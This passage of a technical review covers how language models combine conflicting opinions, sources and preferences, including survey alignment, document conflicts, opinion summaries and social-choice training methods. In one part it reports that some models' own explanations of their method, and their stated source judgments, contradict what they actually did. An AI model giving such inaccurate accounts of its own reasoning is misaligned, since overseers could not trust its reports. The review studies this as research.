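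Liu and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the three surveys from Meister and colleagues. Human answers had an average entropy of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the distributions the models stated and 0.32 for their answer probabilities. GPT-4.1's answer probabilities were the furthest from the human spread, so more capable models didn't necessarily match it better. None of the six is among the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

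The team's remedy is a linear pool of the model's own two distributions:

w · answer probabilities + (1 − w) · stated distribution.

They chose w so that the mixture's top answer usually matched that of the answer probabilities. The two matched on 95.6% of questions, up from 71.6% for the stated distribution alone, but the total variation distance from people's answers worsened from 0.288 to 0.338. Whether the mixture is an improvement therefore depends on how much one values agreement with the model's own answers. The mixture also assumes greedy decoding rather than sampling.

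### Why an evenly divided country scores well

Liu and colleagues found that OLMo's stated answers matched those of the United States best and Mongolia second best, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. The prompts for this ranking named no country. Mongolians' survey answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and stated distributions also tend to be flat, so the two are close whether or not the model has learned anything about Mongolia.

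| | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's stated distribution | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.017 |

The model's raw alignment scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost the same, but it does much better on the United States when measured against an even spread of answers. Myanmar has the lowest raw score, though its difference from the even-spread score is close to Mongolia's.

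The scoring formula also limits how badly a model can do against an evenly divided population. A model that puts all its probability on one end of a four-answer scale gets 0 if everyone is at the other end, but 0.5 if people split evenly over the four answers. A ranking of countries by alignment therefore partly measures how divided each country is. Researchers inferring a model's weights from such a ranking should first subtract the score an even spread would get.

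When the mixture replaced the stated distribution, Mongolia fell from second to tenth place for OLMo and by an average of 11.3 places across the six models. The United States stayed in the top two for every model.

### When the questions or their format change

A model can closely match a country's public opinion on most topics but match it less well on an important one, such as religion. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-Mini's alignment was 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and about 90.2% on those that did. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%.

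The study's other measures don't fully support its claim that this result shows a consistent failure to represent religious views. On two measures that ignore the order of the answers, GPT-4o-Mini's match hardly changed on religious questions, and Gemini's improved slightly. The models may have put about as much probability on wrong answers as before, but on ones further along the scale.

Prompts in local languages brought model answers somewhat closer to local opinion. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala reduced one of these distances, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, from 0.47 to 0.32, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible. The other, the Hellinger distance, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. This is consistent with the earlier finding about Russian, Chinese and Turkish prompts, because a model's answers can move closer to those of a country's people and still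 be closer to those of Americans.

Shankar and colleagues report both an alignment of 0.95 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.88 for a small Llama model in Taiwan. A divergence that high means at least three quarters of the model's probability would have to move to other options to match the public's answers. On a question with four ordered answers, that would keep the alignment below about 0.75, so the two figures probably describe different questions. Scores from different studies may also describe different questions, which makes comparing them risky.

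The answer format can reverse the ranking of models by how closely they match public opinion. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender. Mistral matched people's answers best and Gemma matched them worst when the models chose an option or answered freely. When the models rated their agreement with a statement for each option, Gemma came first and Mistral last.

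The reversal comes partly from how the researchers turned ratings into a distribution. They divided each option's average rating by the total, so ratings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 become shares of 33%, 25%, 25% and 17%. This distribution is flat even though the model agreed twice as strongly with the first statement as with the last. Merzlyakova and colleagues also found that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets have a clear order, so the Wasserstein distance sometimes measures steps between answers that don't lie on a scale.

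*Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* (Pham, Qu and colleagues) finds problems with every common method of estimating a model's answer distribution. Small changes in wording can shift answer probabilities, repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and its results depend on the sampling settings, and the distributions models state themselves are often inaccurate. A result that appears with only one method or format is therefore weak evidence about which pooling rule a model applies.

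### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering might help a model predict disagreement, because the model could consider several points of view. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies, with several people labeling each item. They compared ordinary tuned models with reasoning models trained on tasks with automatically checked answers, at sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

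On items where people disagreed strongly, the reasoning models predicted the split better than ordinary tuned models in only 18% of comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped. But prompting an ordinary tuned model to reason step by step improved its prediction in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on tasks with a single correct answer. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning models' output usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models' output took account of differences in people's backgrounds.

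The same study shows that predicting the majority and predicting the split are different skills. On the strongly disputed items, asking the model for percentages estimated the split better than drawing ten answers in 98.3% of comparisons. On a random sample, the ten answers usually identified the majority label better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt for the ten answers asked for the label people would most likely choose. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the majority label every time, whatever the split.

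Ahnert and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently help two Qwen models match public opinion in political surveys, and in some cases it made the match worse.

### Which rules and weights remain

The survey results rule out linear pooling with equal weight for each person as a general description of tuned models' answer probabilities, because a uniform distribution over the options was closer to people's answers than those probabilities were. The results don't rule out linear pooling with arbitrary weights. Weighting respondents differently can reproduce any distribution over the options they chose, so no single poll could refute that version of the rule.

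Linear pooling can be tested if each group is assigned a weight that stays the same across questions. This version also fails, at least for text-davinci-003, which leaned towards liberals overall but towards conservatives on religion. In text prediction, however, the weights change with the prompt, and conservatives may write a larger share of the text about religion. Linear pooling with weights that vary by topic is therefore still a reasonable account of base models, although their answers don't match public opinion closely enough to confirm it.

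Different pooling weights alone can't explain the answers of tuned models. The 1.35% for a strong economy is far below the figure in any of the three countries that Durmus and colleagues quote, and neither linear nor geometric pooling can go outside the range of its sources on a yes/no question. Sharpening after pooling would produce such extremes, as would a vote in which the largest group decides the answer. GPT-4's improvement at a higher temperature supports sharpening.

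Polls aren't enough to determine which pooling rule preceded the sharpening. A sharpened geometric pool of group opinions could produce the same narrow answers as a sharpened linear pool, and the groups' weights are unknown in both cases. Telling the two apart would require knowing the opinions of the people who wrote the training text and judged the responses, but pollsters survey the general public.

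## How models weigh conflicting documents in the prompt

Conflicting documents in a prompt are the cleanest way to test a pooling rule, because the experimenter writes every source's opinion and can change one at a time. Using invented facts also prevents the model from drawing the answer from its training text.

### Different weights for different sources

Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about 373 fictional entities, such as people, places and products. The two values in each pair, such as two dates of birth, were about equally plausible. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

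Their measure of the preference for table A's source is the change in the probability of A's answer when both tables get a named source:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

If the probability rose from 0.50 to 0.60 when A came from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the government agency would be 10 percentage points.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private people and social media users. The team combined the models' rankings using a voting rule, the single transferable vote, which placed governments first, then newspapers, then individuals. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title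 made little difference.

These preferences violate anonymity, the requirement that swapping two sources' opinions leave the collective opinion unchanged. Anonymity makes sense for an election, but less so for a date of birth, where a civil registry is more likely to be right than a stranger online. The experiment can't show whether the models give each source the right amount of weight, because the sources are fictional and have no record of accuracy.

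Asking a model which source is more credible doesn't reliably reveal these weights. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated credibility judgments with their answers in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. In 38 of them, the model's stated judgment significantly favoured one source type while its answers significantly favoured the other.

### Repeated claims and agreeing sources

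When the weights a model gives its sources are unknown, its response to two conflicting tables can't show whether it pools them linearly or multiplicatively. Adding a third table can distinguish the two rules, because linear pooling adds that table's weight, while multiplicative pooling multiplies by that table's odds.

Schuster and colleagues added support to a claim by a social media user that contradicted a government agency. They did this in three ways.

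| Added support for the social media claim | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| A second user, with an identical table printed separately | 33.9 points |
| The first user's table printed again | 30.0 points |
| A second user, named above the first user's table | 6.2 points |

Both additions that repeated the table reversed the models' preference for the government, but naming a second user above a single table did not. Repeating the claim therefore mattered far more than attributing it to two people. However, a model may easily overlook a second name in a heading, so a clearer description of the agreement might have had a larger effect.

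A pooling rule takes one opinion from each source, so its result shouldn't change when one user repeats a claim. The models' answers did change, so they can't depend only on the sources' opinions. A pooling rule that described the models would have to take each printed text as a separate input, much as near-duplicate responses count separately when developers fit a reward model.

Plain linear pooling doesn't fit the results, even if every printed table counts as a source. If the user's table has weight p and the government's has 1 − p, adding a second copy of the user's table with the same weight raises the probability of the user's answer from p to 2p/(1 + p). That increase is at most about 17 points, well below the average of 30. Multiplicative pooling can produce a 30-point shift, but so can linear pooling followed by sharpening. For example, two tables against one give 0.67 under equal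 weights, and squaring the probabilities and rescaling raises this to 0.80.

The team then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let mere repetition influence the answer. This reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. The team got better results by further training Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as without it. With this training and a prompt about credibility, the shift caused by repetition in conflicts between governments and social media fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

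The order of opinions does not normally affect the result of a pooling rule, but an answer's position in the prompt affected the probability the models gave it. The team therefore presented every conflict in both orders and averaged the results. Stronger position effects were associated with weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), so the reported preferences may be too low.

### When the only source is a bad one

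A model can rank two sources correctly and still repeat the less reliable one when it appears alone. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested models on invented documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories, with prompts that told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. In one task, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures, such as an agency's budget. In another, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the correct response was to decline to answer.

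The models tested included GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They did much better when a reliable document was present. When the only document was unreliable, every model gave that document's figure more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. Models that reason before answering made fewer errors, but larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones in the same family. When asked, all the models could say which sources were more trustworthy.

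We would expect this pattern if the weights always add up to one. Fan fiction may have a weight of 0.05 next to an encyclopedia, but it has a weight of 1 when it is the only source. Unanimity preservation also requires the pooled opinion to match a lone source, because a single source is trivially unanimous. A rule that can ignore a lone source needs another input, such as a starting opinion that weak evidence barely changes. Multiplicative pooling can use its fixed distribution P₀ as the starting opinion, but linear pooling would have to treat the starting opinion as another source.

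### Answers that leave out the conflict

A model could avoid choosing a side by reporting that the documents disagree. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, even without any named sources to help settle the conflict. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, at 59%.

Longer answers have more room to present both sides. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had three models write reports on 100 contested topics from documents that disagreed. They split each report into claims and used a language model to check every claim against every document. For 51% to 54% of the claims, one document supported the claim and another contradicted it. Telling the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this share by only one to two percentage points. More detailed instructions raised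 it to 56% for one model, Qwen3-32B.

These figures probably overstate how often the reports hid a conflict. A report that says "one study found a benefit, and another found none" contains two contradicted claims, even though it describes the disagreement fairly. For the average contradicted claim, fewer than a third of the documents that took a position opposed it, so the reports mostly followed the side with more documents.

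### Summaries of many opinions

The same choice arises when a model summarises hundreds of reviews or public comments. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, cite several earlier studies in which summaries over-represented majority opinions. Their own evidence suggests that this bias depends on the model. They read summaries of critics' reviews for 50 films and found a strong majority bias in the Llama models' summaries, while GPT-5 explicitly distinguished majority from minority views. They chose films for which the models' summaries clearly differed, so the sample doesn't show how common the bias is.

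The team's solution was to combine the opinions before writing the summary. A model recorded each critic's verdict on seven aspects of a film, such as plot and pacing. A formula then found the set of verdicts closest to those of all the critics, and a language model put the result into words. GPT-4.1 scored how well the summaries preserved disagreement, on a scale that went up to 10. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.25 when the model combined the opinions itself and 6.79 when the formula did. Qwen3-14B improved much less, from 6.36 to 6.71.

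However, the formula doesn't necessarily protect minority opinions. If seven of ten critics like the plot, a positive verdict disagrees with three of them and a negative one with seven. If the formula just adds up the distances, the majority's verdict on each aspect is the closest. The summaries may have become more consistent without giving dissenting critics more influence.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines how 18 models summarised opinions from *DeliberationBank*, a collection of 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions. A separate model, trained on people's ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001. In a further survey about tariffs, the opinions of people who believed that most Americans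 disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower.

The gap was consistent across models, but it isn't evidence of unequal treatment. If everyone has equal influence on a summary, a view that 200 people share should get more space than a view that one person holds, and the 200 will find the summary more representative. To detect a bias towards the majority, researchers would have to compare each view's share of the summary with its share of the people. The scores are also approximate, since the scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.5 with people's ratings of representativeness.

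The order of the comments had no consistent effect. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and found that the summaries represented comments near the start about as well as those near the end. Reversing a list could still change which views appear in its summary.

### Tests with ratings

When the inputs are numbers, researchers can calculate exactly what each rule would choose. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four small models the ratings of four imaginary people for 25 to 75 items and asked for a top ten for the group. Llama, Mistral and Phi generally produced lists closest to those obtained by adding up each item's ratings. Gemma's lists were closest to ranking items by their single highest rating, at least with 25 or 50 items. Yet 74% to 84% of Gemma's explanations described averaging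 the ratings, so a model's account of its method is poor evidence of the rule it applied.

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) compared two rules. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case, two users rated option C at 1 and 9, and option D at 4 and 4. The first rule picks C because its total is 10 and D's is 8, while the second picks D because its lower rating is 4 and C's is 1.

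Du generated 600 cases in which the rules disagreed and took another 600 from real film ratings. The table shows how often the recommended option had the highest total when the prompt named no rule.

| Model | Generated ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the second rule. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told to, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences. The models don't each follow a fixed rule either, since repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

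The models usually made a recommendation without mentioning that it depended on the pooling rule. They were able to recognise the choice, because when the users said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost always described the alternatives and asked which one to use.

### Tests with probabilities

The closest test for probabilities is in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026). Each problem has a yes/no question and two sources that make three reports each. Each report has a 65% chance of being correct. The prompt also states the starting probability and how strongly the errors within each source are correlated, so each problem has an exact Bayesian answer.

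Suppose the starting probability is 0.5, and of six independent reports, four say yes and two say no. Someone who saw only one report would give yes a probability of 0.65 if it said yes and 0.35 if it said no. Averaging the six resulting opinions gives 0.55. Multiplying their odds, which is correct here, gives about 0.78.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol appear to have multiplied almost perfectly. Shao and colleagues instructed both models to count each source only once, which discards useful evidence when the reports are independent. Both models followed the instruction in all 744 problems of this type, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. The count-once rule itself has an error of 0.044, so the models' answers without the instruction must have been within about two percentage points of the exact ones on a typical problem.

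Smaller models did worse. When each source's three reports were exact copies, each source should have been counted once, and telling Claude Haiku 5.5 to do this reduced its mean squared error by 0.030. Its original answers were therefore typically off by at least 17 percentage points. When reports from the same source are only partly correlated, the right weight lies between counting the source once and counting every report. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should count as about 1.7 independent reports.

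In these probability exercises, the prompt stated how the evidence was related. The results show that the strongest models can multiply odds and account for shared evidence, but not that they do so with ordinary documents, which rarely come with a stated reliability.

A model may also have an opinion of its own, which then acts as one more source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models' answers changed when a tool or a user proposed one. Their results fit the formula

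new probability of y ∝ (original probability of y)^w · e^(boost for y),

where only the proposed answer gets a boost. Bayesian updating requires w to be 1. In arithmetic problems, it was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models they measured, so the models gave too little weight to their own first opinion.

For example, suppose a model considers the correct answer 18 times as likely as a mistake that a calculator then reports. With w at 0.4, the correct answer's lead shrinks to about 3 to 1 before the boost, so fairly weak evidence can overturn it. Geometric pooling also raises each source's probabilities to a power below one, but its weights add up to one. Because the boost can be any size, the formula doesn't establish that the weights of the model and the calculator do the same.

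Kawada and Kellis also found that repeating a proposal had less effect than first mentioning it, and that the order of the evidence mattered. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. As with unreliable documents, models could judge a source without that judgment affecting their answer.

### The missing experiment

None of these tests gives a model several complete probability distributions and checks which pooling rule its answer matches. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) comes close by having a model combine economists' forecasts, but it tests whether the result is more accurate than a simple average, which doesn't identify the rule.

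A direct experiment could use the two camps that disagree about A, B and C. The prompt would state both camps' probabilities, describe the camps as equally reliable and ask for a single distribution. A second prompt would be the same, except that camp 1's probabilities for B and C would be swapped.

| Rule | A | B | C | A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
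| Geometric | 0.265 | 0.548 | 0.187 | 0.285 |
| Multiplicative | 0.173 | 0.741 | 0.086 | 0.230 |
| Copy camp 1 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.700 |

The swap tests event-wise independence. Further prompts could reverse the order of the camps, repeat one opinion or give both camps the same opinion. Researchers should record the model's answer probabilities as well as the percentages it writes, since the two often differ. For rankings, they could reuse the case of three people who rank A, B, C and two who rank B, C, A, where A wins by majority but B wins by Borda count.

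The experiment should also vary what the prompt says about the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two experts predicting the next flip of a coin that could have any bias. Each has seen one flip land heads, so each gives heads a probability of 2/3. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. Averaging gives 2/3 in both cases and plain multiplication gives 4/5, so only a model that considers where the opinions came from would get both right.

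## Training a model to follow a chosen rule

Standard preference tuning ranks responses by Borda count, whether or not the developer wants it to. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the rule deliberately, by changing what training optimises, how it weights responses or what annotators are asked to do. They tested these methods on small models, mostly with artificial preferences, and none of the papers reports a deployed chatbot trained this way. Halpern and colleagues do find that many prominent deployments use majority labelling, which changes the rule from Borda count to Copeland.

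### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. If one response is drawn from it and one from any other distribution, a random annotator will prefer the first at least half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, that response is the Condorcet winner, and the lottery gives it all the probability. In the running example, 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both other answers by 60 to 40, so the lottery always returns A, whereas the Borda count ranks B first. The lottery would still always return A if the split were 51 to 49, and users would then never see B, the first choice of 49% of annotators.

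When majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes answers. Suppose 45% of annotators rank A, B, C; 30% rank B, C, A; and 25% rank C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. The winning margins are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. If the lottery gives the answers probabilities a, b and c, its expected margins are:

- against A: 0.10c − 0.40b
- against B: 0.40a − 0.50c
- against C: 0.50b − 0.10a

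None of these margins can be negative. Their sum, weighted by a, b and c, is the lottery's margin against itself, which is zero. If all three answers have positive probability, each margin must therefore be zero. Then b = c/4 and a = 5c/4, so the lottery gives A 50%, B 10% and C 40%.

C gets 40% although only 25% of annotators put it first and it has the lowest Borda count. In a cycle like this, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If another 5% of annotators moved C from last place to first, C would stay at 40% and B would double to 20%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, the requirement that moving an answer up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.

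#### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. Developers fit a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one annotators would prefer, instead of scoring each response separately. Training then compares the language model's responses with those from other versions of itself and rewards it for producing the preferred one. At equilibrium, no other model's responses would be preferred to its own more than half the time.

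Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery if indifferent annotators pick at random and training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Arrow's original theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers rules that return a ranking.

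The team tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a base model with about 2 billion parameters, using one prompt that asked for a favourite colour. In one simulated population, two people ranked red, green, blue and three ranked blue, red, green. After 2,048 comparisons, the model trained with standard tuning nearly always answered red, while the one trained towards a maximal lottery nearly always answered blue. When the team removed green from the options, standard tuning favoured blue instead, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. When majority preferences formed an evenly divided cycle, the lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the standard model settled on one arbitrary colour. These results match the theory, but choosing among three colours is much simpler than giving an open-ended answer.

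#### The welfare guarantee

Maximal lotteries ignore how strongly people feel, but they still guarantee users a certain average value. Under the assumptions in Gölz and colleagues' work on distortion, a person prefers a response worth s to one worth t with probability σ(η · (s − t)). For any s and t between 0 and 1,

σ(η · (s − t)) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · s − (σ(η) − 1/2) · t.

Let s be someone's value for a response drawn from the lottery, and t their value for some fixed response. Averaged over people and draws, the left side is at least zero, because the lottery wins at least half its comparisons. The right side must then be at least zero too, so the average value of the fixed response is at most

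(η/4) / (σ(η) − 1/2) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

times the average value of the lottery. This is exactly the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved no rule can improve on when each annotator makes one comparison. For η = 5, the lottery achieves at least 39% of the best possible average value, while the corresponding guarantee for Borda is about 16%.

### Giving each view its share

Kim and colleagues object that a maximal lottery can switch from always giving one answer to always giving another when a few people change their views. They want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. A random dictatorship that returned the randomly chosen person's favourite answer would match those proportions exactly.

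Pairwise comparisons don't reveal people's favourites, though. If half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. Every comparison also splits evenly if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, but then nobody ranks A first. With such data, any rule must give at least one of the three answers a third of the probability or less, although half the population may rank it first. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than a fraction 2/M of its proper share.

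Comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Anyone who puts an answer first prefers it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed the answer's worst result. Call this limit u:

u(y) = the smallest share of annotators who prefer y to any one other answer.

The method gives each answer a probability equal to its u divided by the sum of all the u's. In the running example, A's worst result is 0.6, B's is 0.4 and C's is 0, since everyone prefers B to C. The model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, which exactly matches the sizes of the camps. It also recovers the correct 45%, 30% and 25% in the cycle. In the evenly split populations, it gives each answer a third, including the one that nobody puts first.

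The rule satisfies monotonicity, and it never returns an answer if there is another that everyone prefers. It also prevents a group that makes up a share w of the annotators from raising its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its rankings. The exact limit is often lower, and in the running example neither camp can gain by lying.

The disadvantage of a proportional rule is that the model gives B in 40% of its replies even though 60% of annotators prefer A. On a yes/no question, an answer that 95% of people reject would still appear in one reply out of 20. Every proportional rule conflicts with majority rule, because majority rule gives a Condorcet winner all the probability and leaves none for the answers other people prefer.

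Proportionality can also work against a compromise. Suppose 45% of people rank X, Z, Y and 45% rank Y, Z, X, while the other 10% put Z first and split evenly between X and Y for second. Z beats both X and Y by 55 to 45, so the maximal lottery always returns Z. The proportional method returns X 31% of the time and Y another 31%, although half the population ranks X last and the other half ranks Y last.

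Kim and colleagues use a parameter k to move between the two principles, making each answer's probability proportional to u · e^(k·u). At k = 0 this is the proportional rule, and as k grows it approaches a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the running example, A's probability rises from 0.60 at k = 0 to 0.92 at k = 10.

A test of this trade-off used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard tuning and Nash learning chose films that people preferred to a random one 78% and 77% of the time, but gave some groups' favourites no probability. The proportional method won only 60% of these comparisons, but gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proper share.

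The results were weaker for Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. With 1,000 simulated people and ten colours, the worst-treated colour got only 9% of its proper share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimisation. In two tests on ordinary instructions, where GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, the worst-treated group got 14% and 50% of its share, compared with 13% and 38% under direct preference optimisation.

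### Matching the reward model's percentages

Xiao and colleagues keep the reward model and change the penalty, since the usual penalty brings the starting model's preferences into the result. Their method, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, so training maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − Σ π(y) · log π(y).

The best model then gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r(y)). With two responses, a 51–49 split among annotators stays 51–49 in the model's output. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other penalty gives this result, except versions of it with added terms that don't affect the optimum.

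However, the model matches the reward model, which may not match the annotators. In the running example, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are about 1.24, 1.55 and 0, so the model favours B over A by 58 to 42, even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B. It also gives C 11% of the time, although every annotator prefers B to C.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning with no penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
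| Preference matching | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Proportional method | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first version of preference matching also produced unreadable text. With a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, nearly all of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings are nonsense. The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over all of them, and the reward model has never learned to score them properly. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural text is, reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard tuning.

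The team's solution was to match preferences only among responses that resemble natural language and to penalise all others heavily. This reduced their measure of the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B. A substantial mismatch remained for both models, although in theory the match should be exact.

### Changing the loss or the weights

A developer can also keep the usual pipeline of a reward model followed by tuning, but change how the rewards are fitted. An and colleagues designed losses to imitate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Both rules select a Condorcet winner when there is one, so both rank A first in the running example. In the 45–30–25 cycle, Copeland gives a three-way tie because each answer beats one other. Kemeny ranks A, B, C, which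 overrides only the smallest majority, the 55% who prefer C to A.

If the reward model scores the annotator's choice Δ higher than the alternative, the Kemeny loss is σ(−Δ/τ). For small τ, this is close to 0 when the reward model agrees with the annotator and close to 1 when it disagrees, so the sum over all comparisons is roughly the number of disagreements. But the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so training hardly corrects a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by a wide margin, whereas the standard loss still has a large gradient on such a pair.

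The case for the Copeland loss is less convincing. This loss uses an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, plus a small penalty on large reward gaps. When the curve is steep, each agreement contributes −1 and each disagreement 1, so apart from the penalty, the total counts disagreements as the Kemeny loss does. An and colleagues prove that the loss gets the majority's direction right for a single pair, but the standard loss does too. Their limit theorem concerns wins counted within the learned ranking, so it doesn't show that this ranking follows the annotators' majority wins.

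In simulations with five to nine options, the Copeland loss found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority structure. But if one option beats all the others, Kemeny and Copeland choose the same winner, so those cases can't distinguish the two rules. The simulations gave each option its own reward and didn't involve a language model.

Changing the weights can also keep near-copies of a response from affecting the Borda winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that places responses in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the probability that a random point in that space is closer to it than to any other response. Training then multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses, so responses in a crowded area count for less.

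In the running example, adding three reworded copies of B made A the winner. With the new weights, the four versions share the weight that B had alone. If a response counts as tying with itself, each version then has a Borda count of 0.63 and A has 0.57, the same counts as when B had only one version.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the remedy works if similar responses have similar win rates. A single "not" can reverse an answer while barely changing its wording, so whether this condition holds depends on how the developer measures similarity. Exact copies of a response don't affect maximal lotteries, but if 50.1% of annotators prefer a reworded version of A to the original, the reworded version takes all of A's probability.

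### Asking annotators for probabilities

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, bring opinion pooling directly into preference tuning. Each annotator divides 100% among the candidate answers instead of picking one. The developer combines the reports with the formula

P(o) = c · (P₁(o)^α + … + Pₙ(o)^α)^(1/α),

the family of averages that Razafindralambo and colleagues study, with linear pooling at α = 1 and geometric pooling as α approaches 0. At the extreme where α goes to minus infinity, each answer's score is the lowest probability that anyone gives it.

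For each question with two answers, the algorithm draws one answer from the pooled distribution and labels it the winner. It then trains the model on these labels with direct preference optimisation. This tuning can sharpen the pooled distribution, so the model's output may not match it. If the starting model is evenly split between the two answers and β is 10, a 60–40 pool becomes 98–2 in the model's output.

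Annotators may exaggerate to influence the pool. In one example, one annotator gives the first answer a probability of 60%, and all the others give it 20%. Under the lowest-probability rule, the pooled probability is 33%. If the first annotator claims about 87% instead, the pooled probability rises to 60%, however many others there are.

Park and colleagues prevent this by charging each annotator according to how much further their report moves the pool from the others' reports. Annotators then do best by reporting honestly, provided they care only about the payment and how close the pool is to their own opinion. The scheme covers geometric pooling if distance is measured by the KL divergence from the pool to each report. They suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that companies could adjust annotators' pay.

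They tested other parts of the paper on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-J 6B and LLaMA3 8B. They measured how well personalised reward models predicted individual annotators' choices and showed examples of text produced by combining several rewards, but they did not test the pooling of probability reports or the payments.

### Training on the distribution itself

The most direct approach is to pool the opinions first and train the model to reproduce the result. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, training a model to match the share of respondents who chose each answer in OpinionQA's polls. These shares are a linear pool of the respondents' opinions. The training used the same loss as text prediction.

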